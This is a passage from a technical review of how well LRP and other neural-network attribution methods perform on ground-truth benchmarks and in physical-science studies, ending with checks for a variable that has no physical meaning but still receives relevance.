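The largest test of LRP against a known answer uses questions about computer-drawn scenes. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) generated 10,000 scenes, each with three to ten coloured shapes on a plain grey surface, and 39,761 simple questions, each about a property of a single object, such as its colour or material. Their network answered 98.2% of these questions correctly. The known answer is the outline of the object each question asks about, since the background contains no information.

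They scored each heatmap in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the relevance that lies inside the outline. For rank accuracy, if the outline contains 400 pixels, they take the 400 highest-scoring pixels and count what fraction of them lie inside it. The average outline covers 428 of 16,384 pixels, so a heatmap with the same value everywhere would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03. They compared ten methods, including these:

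| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP: α1β0, with z-B at the pixels | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| α1β0 in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Input times gradient | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM (uses only the last convolutional layer) | 0.09 | 0.17 |

LRP also ranked first on harder questions about several objects, with a mass accuracy of 0.82 for the strictest choice of outlines. But its performance depended heavily on the rule, and using LRP-ε in every layer gave very poor results.

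Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the simple questions, so the table shows how well each method can do when it is tuned on known answers. Integrated Gradients, for example, scores only 0.27 with a black image as its reference. They kept the same settings for the harder questions, so those results are a somewhat better guide to how the methods perform without known answers, although the scenes were the same.

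The scoring also ignores the sign of the relevance. For LRP's mass accuracy, Arras and colleagues squared the relevances before adding up the colour channels, which gives large values extra weight. If one pixel on the object has a relevance of 3 and one in the background has a relevance of 1, squaring raises the mass accuracy from 75% to 90%.

A heatmap can also highlight the right object without explaining the answer. If the question is about the colour of a ball, the ball is the right place to look whether the network answers "red" or "brown". The good result for α1β0 is therefore compatible with Sixt and Landgraf's finding, on a similar task, that its heatmaps for right and wrong answers looked the same. Arras and colleagues saw no sign that this weakness spoiled α1β0's explanations in their 12-layer network, but comparing heatmaps with object outlines could not have revealed it.

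A plain background also leaves out suppressor variables. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* adds them deliberately, in images of 8 × 8 pixels, where pixel $i$ has the value

$$p\,a_i\,y + q\,d_i\,u + r\,n_i.$$

Here $y$ is the class (1 or −1), and the pattern $a$ places it in the upper left and lower left corners. The distractor $u$ is a random number unrelated to the class, and the pattern $d$ places it in the upper left and upper right corners. The last term is noise, and $p$, $q$ and $r$ set the strength of each part. The upper right corner contains no information about the class, but a classifier can use it to subtract the distractor from the upper left corner. By the paper's definition, a correct explanation gives the upper right corner no importance.

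The experiment used linear classifiers and 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. Even when the classifiers were almost perfect, both versions of LRP (LRP-0 and α2β1) gave the upper right corner about as much relevance as the upper left. They gave less to the lower left, where the signal is free of the distractor. This is what the analytic result for suppressors predicts.

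PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate the signal from the training data, came close to a perfect score. However, their heatmaps for single images closely matched their average heatmaps and barely resembled the images themselves. In this benchmark, the correct answer is the same for every image, so a method can score well without responding to the individual image.

In both benchmarks, a winning method was developed partly by the benchmark's authors. Samek helped develop LRP, as the Berlin research institute BIFOLD mentions in its account of CLEVR-XAI, and Müller, an author of the suppressor benchmark, helped develop PatternNet and PatternAttribution. A method and a test designed by the same people may rest on the same idea of what an explanation is for, though that doesn't make either result wrong.

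*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the suppressor benchmark to nonlinear tasks. The images contain T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on backgrounds of plain noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing correlates background pixels with those in the shapes, making the background pixels suppressors. The paper tested 16 methods, including LRP, and many of the popular ones often failed to do significantly better than random scores or an edge-detection filter.

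One of their tasks shows a problem with the definition of importance. Every image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match. As with the two gene variants, neither shape alone is associated with the class. Clark and colleagues still count the pixels of both shapes as important because they used both to define the class. So even closely related benchmarks need different definitions of a correct answer once variables interact.

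### Known contributions in a sum

An outline shows where relevance belongs but not how much each variable should receive. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built a regression task that supplies the amounts. Each input is a world map of sea surface temperature anomalies, which are departures from the normal temperature for the season, at 458 grid points. They drew a million such maps at random, using the correlations between places in real monthly observations. The target is a sum with one term for each grid point:

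$$F(\mathbf{x}) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458}), \qquad C_i(0) = 0.$$

Each $C_i$ is a line with five bends, so warm and cold anomalies can have different effects. The correct attribution to grid point $i$ is its own term, $C_i(x_i)$. This measures the contribution relative to an input of zero, which here means a normal temperature.

A network with six hidden layers explained just over 99% of the variation in 100,000 test maps, compared with 65% for linear regression. The average correlation between its LRP-0 heatmaps and the true contributions was about 0.8. Integrated Gradients did equally well, as did occlusion, which sets one input at a time to zero and records the change in the output. Plain gradients had a correlation of almost zero, because they measure the output's sensitivity to each input rather than each input's contribution.

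The α1β0 rule gave every grid point the same sign as the prediction. In one example, it assigned positive relevance to the whole Atlantic, which had lowered the output. Its scores matched the absolute size of the true contributions better than they matched the positive contributions alone, so it highlighted important places whether they raised or lowered the output. It did not mix up the signs when Mamalakis and colleagues used it on a linear model.

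LRP-0 can be wrong here even if the network has learned the sum exactly. Suppose one term rises with a slope of 1 up to $x = 1$ and then falls with a slope of −1. At $x = 1.5$ its true contribution is 0.5, but LRP-0 multiplies the input by the slope at that point and gets −1.5. For the same network, Integrated Gradients (with a reference of zero) and occlusion would both recover every term.

These two methods also reached only about 0.8, so most of their shortfall must come from the network. Neighbouring grid points have similar temperatures, so a network can shift part of one point's effect to its neighbour and lose hardly any accuracy. The network explained 99% of the variation in the target but divided it among the inputs differently from the true function.

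### Known equations: the Lorenz-63 system

In a sum, no variable changes the effect of another, which is rarely true of a physical system. Higgs and colleagues therefore used the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection in a fluid, in which the variables interact:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10\,(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x\,(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

Their network is an emulator, which replaces the step-by-step solution of these equations. It receives $x$, $y$ and $z$ and forecasts their values 0.25 time units later, which would otherwise take 25 steps. They generated a path of 200,000 steps and used 64% of it for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. The emulator explained 99.99% of the variation in the test portion (R² = 0.9999). They then computed explanations for states on a separate path.

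The equations don't determine a single correct attribution, so Higgs and colleagues calculated a reference for each of the three families of methods. Each reference starts from the tangent-linear model, a table of nine numbers that gives the effect of a tiny change in each starting value on each forecast value. The table is calculated from the governing equations without using the network.

For sensitivity methods, the reference is the tangent-linear model itself. For input times gradient and LRP, whose reference point is implicit, the reference is the tangent-linear model with each entry multiplied by the corresponding starting value. For Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, which use a chosen baseline, Higgs and colleagues average the tangent-linear model along a straight path from the baseline to the actual state, then multiply by each variable's difference from its baseline value.

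The product $xy$ in the third equation shows how far apart these references can be. If $x$ is 2 and $y$ is 4, the product is 8:

| Reference for the product | x | y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 4 | 2 | not meaningful |
| State-weighted (for LRP) | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Path-integrated, from x = 1, y = 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7 |

The most important variable is $x$ in the first row and $y$ in the last, and the two are equally important in the middle row. Each row is a correct answer to a different question. The values in the last row add up to the change in the product, from 1 to 8. The state-weighted values add up to twice the product. Input times gradient double counts in the same way when a network multiplies two signals.

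Higgs and colleagues compared seven methods with the references at 500 states. In this table, a matched comparison uses the reference for the method's own family, and the ranges are for the two families of attribution methods:

| Measure | Matched reference | Mismatched reference |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on sign | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.65 to 0.76 |
| Correlation of magnitudes | 0.86 to 0.99, except α1β0 | 0.19 to 0.33 |

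Signs agree fairly well even in mismatched comparisons, because the references all use the same derivatives. Magnitudes are a stricter test, because weighting by the state or averaging along a path changes them a lot. Judging LRP only against the path-integrated reference might therefore lead someone to conclude wrongly that it does not describe the emulator.

The choice of rule also matters within the LRP family. In the earlier comparison, LRP-ε and LRP-γ had a correlation of 0.95 with input times gradient when the signs were kept, while α1β0 had a correlation of only 0.68.

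The good result for LRP-ε follows partly from the choice of reference, which is input times gradient with the derivatives taken from the physics. LRP-ε will therefore score well whenever the emulator has learned the right derivatives. The comparison can't show whether multiplying a state by a derivative is a good way to measure a contribution, so Higgs and colleagues call each reference a ground truth only for its own family.

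### Why an accurate forecast can have a wrong explanation

In the study, the emulator's forecasts tended to be better in the two stable lobes of the butterfly-shaped path, but the explanations unexpectedly tended to agree better with the physics in the unstable region between them.

To measure this, Higgs and colleagues calculated how much more strongly the system stretches a small change in one direction than in another. As this ratio rose, the explanation error fell for six of the seven methods, with correlations of −0.46 to −0.80 for the matched references. The forecast error rose only weakly, with a correlation of 0.23. This evidence is indirect because it relates each error to the stretching, not to the other error.

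An emulator can forecast accurately and still give a wrong explanation, because it is trained to match the right values, not the right slopes. Suppose its forecast differs from the truth by a small ripple, $0.01\sin(100x)$. The forecast is off by at most 0.01, but the slope can be off by as much as 1. If the true slope is 10, the emulator's slope lies between 9 and 11, and the explanation is nearly right. If the true slope is 0.5, the emulator's slope lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so even its sign can be wrong.

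In the stable lobes, the forecast responds weakly to small changes, and many wrong slopes are compatible with a good forecast. Higgs and colleagues interpret the good agreement in the unstable region, where the response is strong, as a sign that the emulator has learned the local dynamics. The ripple example suggests a more modest interpretation, because the same absolute error in the slope is a smaller relative error where the slope is steep.

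Explanations still tend to be better when the model is more accurate. In the sea surface temperature benchmark, input times gradient had an average correlation with the true contributions of about 0.8 for the network and only 0.55 for the much less accurate linear model. But a high R² does not guarantee a correct explanation. If an emulator reaches the right value in a physically wrong way, an LRP score can describe the emulator faithfully and still be wrong about the physics.

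### How the designs define a correct answer

A method can pass one of these tests and fail another on exactly the same model. Take the earlier suppressor example, in which $f = x_1 - x_2$ and the inputs are 4 (signal plus noise) and 3 (noise alone). LRP-0 gives them 4 and −3, and α1β0 gives them 1 and 0. Applying each design's definition to this model gives:

| Design | Correct answer | LRP-0 | α1β0 |
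|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | All relevance where the signal is, on x₁ | 64% of squared relevance | 100% |
| Additive benchmark | Each variable's own term: 4, −3 | Exact | Wrong |
| Suppressor images | Nothing on x₂ | Fails | Passes |
| Lorenz-63, state-weighted | Value times derivative: 4, −3 | Exact | Wrong |

If the noise is −3 instead, the inputs are −2 and −3, and α1β0 assigns them relevances of 0 and 1. The rule then fails all four tests, so its success in the table depended on the noise value used there.

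The disagreement is about x₂. In the additive benchmark, a variable counts as relevant if it has a term in the function, even if it is unrelated to the target, whereas in the suppressor images it counts as relevant only if it is related to the target. No attribution can satisfy both definitions when a suppressor is present. A physicist should therefore give more weight to the additive and Lorenz-63 results when asking whether the network's output depends on a meaningless variable, and to the suppressor images, where LRP did badly, when asking whether the variable is related to the target.

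### From simulated data to a real task

Failures carry over to real tasks more readily than successes. LRP gave relevance to suppressors even in a linear classifier with 64 inputs, so nobody can assume it will avoid them in a deep network. A success may depend on the test being simple. The Lorenz-63 emulator has only three inputs and three hidden layers. LRP-0 was too noisy to interpret in the much deeper network for atmospheric rivers.

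Results also depend on the type of data. LRP-ε did very poorly on CLEVR-XAI, but Arras and colleagues note that it had worked well for text and recurrent networks. *XAI-TRIS* found that explanations could differ vastly between architectures trained on the same task. It is unknown how often suppressors distort explanations in practice, and the frequency probably varies between fields, so *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* recommends running simulations with realistic data from one's own field.

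The easiest way to stay close to real data is to keep the real inputs and replace only the target, so that the inputs retain their correlations, units and padding. Mamalakis and colleagues drew new inputs from a normal distribution, which preserves the correlations but not every physical constraint. It could produce a dew point above the temperature, or a sine and cosine whose squares don't add up to 1. Another option is to add a known signal to realistic data. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* does this with MRI scans that contain artificial lesions.

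The user then writes down a function for the new target. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) gives a recipe for tables with 20 variables, of which only five affect the target. If the function is linear, the user can calculate each variable's correct share from its weight and its distance from the mean. If it is nonlinear, the user changes each input slightly to find the true function's slope for that input, then multiplies the slope by the input. This multiplication favours methods that do the same, such as LRP-0. Occluding inputs of the true function is an alternative, but it has its own convention for handling interactions between variables.

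To investigate a suspicious variable, the user needs more than one simulated target. For the outdoor temperature in a collider dataset, there could be three:

- **No role.** The target doesn't depend on the temperature, and the temperature doesn't help to remove noise from any other input. Relevance on it must then come from the rule, the coding of the inputs or imperfect training.
- **Suppressor.** The target still doesn't depend on the temperature, but the user adds a temperature-dependent error to the energy readings. This shows how much relevance a useful correction receives.
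- **Real contribution.** The target includes a temperature term of known size, which shows whether LRP would detect a genuine effect and get its sign right.

The user should train the same architecture on each target, with the same preprocessing and propagation rules as in the real task, and repeat the training several times to see how much the scores vary. Suppose the temperature receives 1% to 3% of the absolute relevance when it has no role, 15% to 25% when it is a suppressor, and 20% in the real task. The rule and the coding are then unlikely to have caused the real score, which is well above 3% and within the range for a suppressor. This doesn't prove that the temperature is a suppressor, because the real target may depend on the inputs in a way that none of the simulations included.

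If the simulated target has no noise, the network can reach nearly perfect accuracy, so any remaining error in the explanations comes mostly from the explanation method. But if the real network explains only 80% of the variation, its explanations will also be less accurate because of what it failed to learn. Running each simulation once without noise and once with enough noise to match the real network's accuracy separates the two effects.

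Researchers in some fields can also compare a network with known physics directly. Weather centres have tangent-linear models for their forecasting systems, although these models only approximate the atmosphere. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2026 comparison by Tian and colleagues, in which the weather network GraphCast overestimated the effect of moisture by a factor of about ten. The gradients were numerically exact, so the explanation accurately described the network's error about the physics.

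## Published uses in the physical sciences

Scientists who use LRP on a real problem rarely know the correct explanation, but they can often test part of the one LRP gives. Two studies from 2020 turned relevance scores into formulas that others can check without the network. Studies of particle jets and climate maps have mostly had to test explanations by retraining, altering inputs or judging physical plausibility.

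### From relevance to a formula

Craven, Jejjala and Kar (2020), in *Disentangling a Deep Learned Volume Formula*, used LRP to find out how a neural network predicts one property of a mathematical knot from another. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and mathematicians tell knots apart by quantities that stay the same however someone bends the loop. A network could already predict one of these, the hyperbolic volume, from another, the Jones polynomial, with an average error of about 2.5%, but nobody knew how. The hyperbolic volume measures the space around the knot in a curved geometry.

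They calculated the polynomial's value at evenly spaced points on the unit circle (complex numbers of size 1) and gave a network the real and imaginary parts of each value. Their propagation rule gave every input an equal share of each bias, so it could have assigned relevance to inputs that the network ignores. But the relevance fell on the same few points for different knots. When they trained new networks on those points alone, for 18 different sets of points, the error never rose by more than 0.9 percentage points and sometimes fell.

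The real and imaginary parts are variables with no meaning by themselves. Multiplying the polynomial by a power of its variable shifts size from one part to the other, but leaves the magnitude of the complex number unchanged. Craven and colleagues found that a network did just as well with the magnitude alone. They then plotted it against the volume, saw a logarithmic curve and fitted

$$V \approx 6.20\,\log\big(|J(e^{3\pi i/4})| + 6.77\big) - 0.94,$$

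where $J$ is the Jones polynomial and $V$ the volume. The average error on 1.7 million knots is 2.86%. Guessing the average volume every time gives an error of 12%, and a formula of the same form with $J(-1)$, the value that earlier work had used, gives 6.2%. There is little room for improvement, because knots that share a Jones polynomial typically differ in volume by about 3%.

The formula's accuracy doesn't depend on LRP being right, so it is an independent check on LRP's result. Craven and colleagues also refitted the formula at every angle on the half circle. The lowest error was 2.83% at 2.3 radians, close to the 3π/4 (2.36 radians) that LRP had identified. Several other points do almost as well, so the input LRP found is sufficient to predict the volume but is not the only one that would work.

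In *Towards Novel Insights in Lattice Field Theory with Explainable Machine Learning*, Blücher, Kades and colleagues (2020) simulated a quantum field on a 16 × 16 × 16 grid. Depending on κ, a parameter that controls how strongly neighbouring grid points interact, the field values line up (the ferromagnetic phase), alternate in sign (the antiferromagnetic phase) or have no overall order (the paramagnetic phase). Physicists recognise the ferromagnetic phase by the magnetisation, which is the average field, and the antiferromagnetic phase by the staggered magnetisation, which is the average after reversing the sign at every second point.

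They first trained a network to infer κ from the sizes of these two averages and 16 measures of correlation over time. They used the w-squared rule at the input and α1β0 in the layers above. Relevance went to the magnetisation in the ferromagnetic phase and to the staggered magnetisation in the antiferromagnetic phase, as physics predicts. A random forest, a model made of many decision trees, gave a similar pattern. In the paramagnetic phase, a correlation measure received much of the relevance, but the network's predictions there were poor. The rules divide up the whole output even if none of the inputs is informative, so a high score doesn't mean that an input is a good predictor.

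Blücher and colleagues then trained a convolutional network on the raw field. A grid point's position has no physical meaning, because the same laws hold everywhere on the grid. They therefore summed the relevance over all positions to get one score for each of the network's five filters, the small patterns of weights that the network applies at every position. One filter had become inactive during training. Two computed the magnetisation, one for each sign, and another computed the staggered magnetisation.

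The remaining filter had the most relevance in the paramagnetic phase and matched no standard quantity. Blücher and colleagues wrote a similar formula that measures differences between neighbouring blocks of the field. When they added this quantity to the first network's inputs, that network became about as accurate in the paramagnetic phase as the convolutional network.

The magnetisation filters kept fairly high relevance in the paramagnetic phase, where the magnetisation is close to zero. Blücher and colleagues took this to mean that the network still uses them. However, local fluctuations also activate these filters, and the α1β0 rule assigns relevance to any active neuron with a positive weight, so the score could reflect either the network's use of the filters or the rule itself. Switching the filters off in that phase would show whether the output depends on them.

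### Separately trained networks

In collider physics, a formula is rarely available, and researchers more often use LRP to rank variables. In *Explainable AI for ML jet taggers using expert variables*, Agarwal, Hay and colleagues (2020) applied LRP to networks that classify jets, the narrow sprays of particles that come out of collisions. The networks had to distinguish ordinary jets from those produced when a Z boson decays into two bottom quarks. They received low-level data, such as an image of the jet, and "expert variables", quantities that physicists had designed for this purpose. The researchers used LRP-ε in the dense layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional ones.

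The researchers began with artificial jets, for which they knew which variables distinguished the classes. Each jet had two parts, called subjets. The classes differed only in the angle between the subjets and the subjets' shares of the momentum, not in the subjets' radii. The researchers gave a network these variables and a 16 × 16 image, and trained it four times.

The angle and the momentum share received the most relevance every time, and the radii received little. But the relevance of the image varied between about 0 and 0.1, on a scale where the highest score for each jet is 1. The order of the less important inputs changed between trainings, although the four networks classified jets almost equally well. Using more data did not remove the differences. In a recurrent network, most of the relevance went to the momentum shares of individual particles, which contain the same information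 as the momentum share of the subjet.

Overlapping inputs make such differences possible. Suppose two inputs are always equal and the best prediction is their common value. Any two weights that add up to 1 then give the best prediction. If both inputs are 2, a network with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives them LRP-0 relevances of 1.8 and 0.2, while a network with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gives them 0.6 and 1.4. The two networks rank the inputs in opposite order but make the same prediction in every case that can occur.

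Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend training a network several times, averaging the results and treating the spread as an uncertainty. Whether the average is the right number depends on the question. Suppose the angle φ₁ receives 40% of the relevance in the classifier that an experiment uses, but only 2% to 5% when the physicists retrain it. The low scores suggest that the task doesn't require φ₁, but the classifier in use may still depend on it.

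For the realistic task, the researchers simulated 552,000 jets. The most relevant variables included the jet's mass, measures of its shape and signs of long-lived particles, all of which make physical sense. As a check, they trained a network on a list of the jet's particles and only the five most relevant expert variables. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random Z jet above a random ordinary jet, was 0.994, compared with 0.995 when all the expert variables were included.

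This confirms that the five variables are enough, but not that LRP ranked them correctly. The researchers did not try five low-ranked variables, which might have done nearly as well if they overlap with the top five. The image had more relevance than any single expert variable, but the comparison is uneven because the image's score is a sum of absolute values over 256 pixels. If every pixel had 1% of the top score, the image would score 2.56, while a single variable can't exceed 1.

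### Vertex momentum and the track-quality tag

*FAIR AI Models in High Energy Physics* compares relevance and removal in more detail, using the Higgs-boson classifier introduced in the first section. This graph network distinguishes ordinary jets from jets produced when a Higgs boson decays into two bottom quarks. It takes 30 measurements for each of up to 60 particle tracks, and 14 for each of up to five secondary vertices, which are points where a longer-lived particle decayed. Zeros fill the empty slots. The researchers used LRP-γ to avoid large scores that cancel, because many inputs are strongly correlated.

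They also masked each measurement in turn by setting it to zero in every track or vertex. Masking the measurements with the highest relevance lowered the AUC most. Tracks had more relevance for ordinary jets, and vertices had more for Higgs jets. This makes sense because particles containing bottom quarks travel a measurable distance before they decay.

The relevance scores did not match the effect of masking for three measurements of a vertex: its momentum, and its momentum and energy relative to the jet. The momentum had very high relevance and the two relative quantities had little, yet masking either relative quantity lowered the AUC a lot. Both have a correlation of 0.85 with the momentum, and the researchers concluded that LRP-γ had concentrated relevance on one of several correlated inputs and suppressed it in the others.

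The LRP-γ rule can cause this imbalance. Suppose three nearly identical inputs contribute 2, −0.5 and −0.5 to an output of 1. LRP-0 gives them exactly these relevances. LRP-γ with γ = 1 doubles the positive contribution and rescales all three to sum to 1, which gives 1.33, −0.17 and −0.17. Removing either of the last two inputs would change the output by 0.5, three times the size of its score. But the paper does not include LRP-0 scores, so training may have caused some of the imbalance. Masking is also a problem because it can create an impossible vertex, with high momentum and zero relative momentum. The study fits none of the three cases of a variable without physical meaning, because all three quantities are meaningful and related to the target. It would be a mistake to read the low scores as evidence that the network ignores the relative quantities.

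The track-quality tag from the first section is a better example of such a variable. It is a number that stands for a category, with zero marking an empty slot. To explain its high relevance, the researchers suggested that the tag adds to the scores of both classes and that the softmax cancels its effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because masking a contribution that cancels completely would not change the predictions. Applying LRP to the difference between the two class scores would show how much of the contribution cancels.

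The output changes when the tag does, so the dependence is not an artefact of the propagation rule. The tag could still be a code with no meaning by itself, which the network uses to recognise empty slots. It could also be unrelated to the target but indicate how far to trust a track's other measurements. Masking can't distinguish these possibilities because it marks real tracks as absent, which never happened in training. Shuffling the tag among real tracks would be more informative because it would leave the code for empty slots intact.

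The researchers retrained the network without the two relative quantities, 14 other measurements that had barely mattered, and the tag. The AUC was 99.00%, compared with 99.02% for the original network.

### Maps of the ocean and atmosphere

LRP was new to the geosciences when Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019), in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, tried it on well-known climate patterns. Their first network classified maps of sea surface temperature anomalies as El Niño or La Niña, the warm and cold phases of a cycle in the tropical Pacific. They propagated relevance with a rule that follows only positive weights, and used the w-squared rule at the input.

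The network was right in all 168 test months, and most of the relevance lay in the tropical Pacific. Some lay in the North Pacific, and Toms and colleagues attributed this to a correlation between the two regions found in earlier research. This explanation is reasonable but untested. The labels came from an index that averages the temperature over a fixed box in the tropical Pacific, so North Pacific temperatures were not used to define them. The network may have learned to use the correlation, or the w-squared rule may have assigned relevance to the North Pacific because of small weights that hardly affect the output. Setting the North Pacific anomalies to zero and checking whether the predictions change would help to distinguish these possibilities.

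The index is a linear average of the temperatures in the box, so a linear model that computed this average should classify nearly every month correctly. This also casts doubt on Toms and colleagues' inference that the network's nonlinearity was important, which they based on a linear regression method getting only 81.5% of the months right.

They also reported that relevance moved between the eastern and central Pacific according to the type of El Niño. The w-squared rule limits how this can be interpreted. Under this rule, each of the eight neurons in the network's first hidden layer spreads its relevance over the map in fixed proportions, so every month's heatmap is a mixture of the same eight patterns. The temperature at a location can affect the relevance there only by changing how much each pattern contributes.

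A second network predicted whether a place on the west coast of North America would be warmer or colder than normal about two months later. It was right 67% of the time. Relevance again fell on the tropical and North Pacific, and the North Pacific became more important at shorter lead times. Toms and colleagues supported this pattern with earlier research and with the "optimal input", an artificial map that makes the network as confident as possible. The optimal input comes from the same network, so its agreement with LRP can't show that the network had learned the right physics. Linear regression is a more independent comparison. It also emphasised the tropical Pacific at long lead times, but it still emphasised that region at short ones.

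Radke, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining neural networks for detection of tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers*, used much larger maps from a climate simulation. Their networks labelled each of 768 × 1,152 grid points as part of a tropical cyclone, part of an atmospheric river or background. The inputs were the moisture in the air column, the sea-level pressure and two wind components. They calculated relevance with the LRP-0 rule. Relevance for cyclones lay on moisture peaks and circular winds, and relevance for rivers lay on long bands of moist air.

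Less sensibly, the circular winds around storms outside the tropics counted as evidence against an atmospheric river, although these rivers are often connected to such storms. The network also found a river where the expert had marked none. Radke and colleagues examined the relevance there and argued that a human expert could also have called it a river. Relevance cannot settle whether the network or the expert was right, because it can only show what the network responded to.

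The most puzzling result was that moisture close to its average value seemed to be irrelevant to rivers, for which they knew no physical reason. They suspected the standardised inputs, because LRP-0 gives no relevance to an input of zero, which in this case means an average value. To test this, they added 10 to every standardised input and trained the network again. It detected the features about as well as before, but the explanation changed:

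| Input | Original explanation for rivers | Was it plausible? | After adding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moisture near the average | Little relevance | No | Relevant |
| Weak winds | Little relevance | Yes | Relevant |
| Sea-level pressure | Weak, noisy relevance | Yes | Relevance along the rivers |

Physical judgement was enough to reveal the problem with moisture. It would have missed the other two, because it is plausible that the network relies on strong winds and that pressure carries little information about rivers. The likely cause in all three rows is the method's hidden zero. Here the method withheld relevance from inputs that the network probably used, which is the reverse of assigning relevance to an input that the network ignores.

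The shift may change what the scores measure, so the new maps cannot be assumed to be the correct ones. Most standardised inputs lie between −1 and 1, so after the shift they lie between 9 and 11. If LRP-0 roughly equals input times gradient in this network, the scores become about ten times the gradient, which measures sensitivity. The shifted network may also have learned a slightly different function.

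Radke and colleagues also ran two checks that did not depend on how the maps looked. First, they ranked 16 variables by relevance and retrained the network on smaller sets of them. Three variables (moisture and the two wind components) gave better results than all 16, although they chose and tested the sets on the same data. Second, they reasoned that if relevance lies close to each feature, the network should still work on a regional map. It did for features wholly inside the region, but often failed for those cut off by the border.

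Radke and colleagues trained each network five times and explained only the one that performed best, so how much the relevance varies between trainings is unknown. They also compared two architectures. Both relied most on moisture, but surface temperature had more relevance in one than in the other.

### Why plausibility is weak evidence

An explanation can look right simply because the method was unlikely to produce a different one. In *Explaining machine-learned particle-flow reconstruction*, Mokhtar, Kansal and colleagues (2021) applied standard LRP rules to a graph network that combines detector signals and identifies the particles that caused them. They found that electric charge was much more relevant for identifying charged hadrons than neutral ones, and described this as expected.

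However, the inputs include a charge only for tracks, which charged particles leave. Neutral particles normally leave only energy deposits, so their charge entry is empty. If the software stores an empty entry as zero, any rule that multiplies by the input will give that entry zero relevance, even if the network uses the missing charge to recognise neutral hadrons.

Mokhtar and colleagues also plotted the relevance of the azimuthal angle φ, a coordinate with no meaning by itself, but they discussed only the charge. The network might use the angle to find neighbouring signals, or it might have learned something about the detector's orientation. Shifting all the angles together, as suggested earlier for the Higgs example, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

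The studies differ in how much their checks could have revealed:

| Study | Main check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Craven and colleagues | Retraining; a formula | Confirmed that the chosen inputs suffice |
| Blücher and colleagues | Known order parameters; a new input | Confirmed the main filters |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Artificial jets; repeated training | Confirmed the top variables, but not the order of the rest |
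| *FAIR AI Models in High Energy Physics* | Masking; retraining | Contradicted the low scores of two variables |
| Radke and colleagues | Retraining with shifted inputs | Overturned two plausible readings |
| Toms and colleagues | Regression; earlier research | Broad agreement, with the North Pacific untested |
| Mokhtar and colleagues | Expectation | Agreement |

The three studies that reported problems with their explanations had all retrained their networks. Toms and Mokhtar and their colleagues reported none, but their checks were unlikely to find such problems.

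A check's usefulness depends on how often wrong explanations pass it. As a hypothetical example, suppose an explanation is equally likely to be right or wrong, and 95% of right explanations and 70% of wrong ones look plausible. Finding an explanation plausible then raises the probability that it is right only from 50% to 58%. If 95% of right explanations but only 20% of wrong ones pass a retraining test, passing it raises the probability to 83%.

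Many wrong explanations probably look plausible. Physicists choose inputs they expect to matter, so relevance on almost any of them will seem reasonable. In climate data, distant regions are often correlated, and an earlier paper has usually linked them. Heatmaps also tend to follow visible structures in the input, whatever the network has learned.

Plausibility is stronger evidence when researchers say in advance what they expect and what would count against it. Toms and colleagues could have done this by predicting how much relevance should fall inside the box that defines the El Niño index.

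Judging explanations by plausibility also makes discoveries harder. The filter that Blücher and colleagues found for the paramagnetic phase matched no standard quantity, so a physicist who trusted only familiar explanations might have dismissed it as an artefact. The improvement in another network's predictions justified taking it seriously.

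## What to do when a meaningless variable receives relevance

A physicist who finds 40% of the relevance on φ₁ should determine which of the three cases applies before changing anything, because the remedy for one case can do harm in another. For example, removing a suppressor makes the predictions worse, and changing the propagation rule does not fix a confounded network.

### Finding out which case applies

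Four checks separate most of the possibilities, starting with the cheapest:

1. Change the rule. Recompute the score under LRP-0, and vary the variable over its whole range in many different cases. If the output never moves, the score came from the method.
2. Shift the reference. Measure the variable from another sensible zero, such as its training average, and correct the first-layer biases so that the output stays the same. If the score changes a lot, it mostly measured the distance from an arbitrary zero.
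3. Test the variable's association with the target, both alone and given the other inputs.
4. Retrain the network several times without the variable, and compare the accuracy on the usual test data and on data from another source.

Disagreement between explanations is weak evidence on its own. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5. They advise checking that both explanations used the same output, features and reference before concluding that the methods disagree.

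The test of association can distinguish a confounder from a suppressor, but relevance scores can't. A confounder is associated with the target on its own. Wilming and colleagues explain that a suppressor is associated with the target only when we know the value of an input that the suppressor and target both influence. In the earlier example, x₂ has a correlation of 0 with the signal overall, but −1 among cases with the same x₁, because more noise then means less signal.

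One variable from a meaningful pair produces the same pattern. In a symmetrical detector, φ₁ contains information about the Higgs boson only once φ₂ is known. The partner variable helps to distinguish the two cases. x₁ is associated with the target on its own because it contains the signal, whereas φ₂ alone is as uninformative as φ₁. But the two gene variants from the earlier example would look just like the two angles, so the physicist also needs to know how the variables arose.

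Retraining tests association given the other inputs more thoroughly than a correlation does, because a correlation can miss a nonlinear relationship. Testing many variables can also produce false associations by chance, on average two for every forty unrelated variables tested at the usual 5% level.

| Results | What they suggest | What they leave undecided |
|---|---|---|
| The output never responds | The method produced the score | Whether the variable matters in cases unlike those tested |
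| The output responds, and the score changes a lot with the zero | Much of the score measures an arbitrary zero | Why the network depends on the variable |
| No association alone, but one given the other inputs; accuracy falls without the variable | A suppressor, half of a pair or an interaction | Which of these it is |
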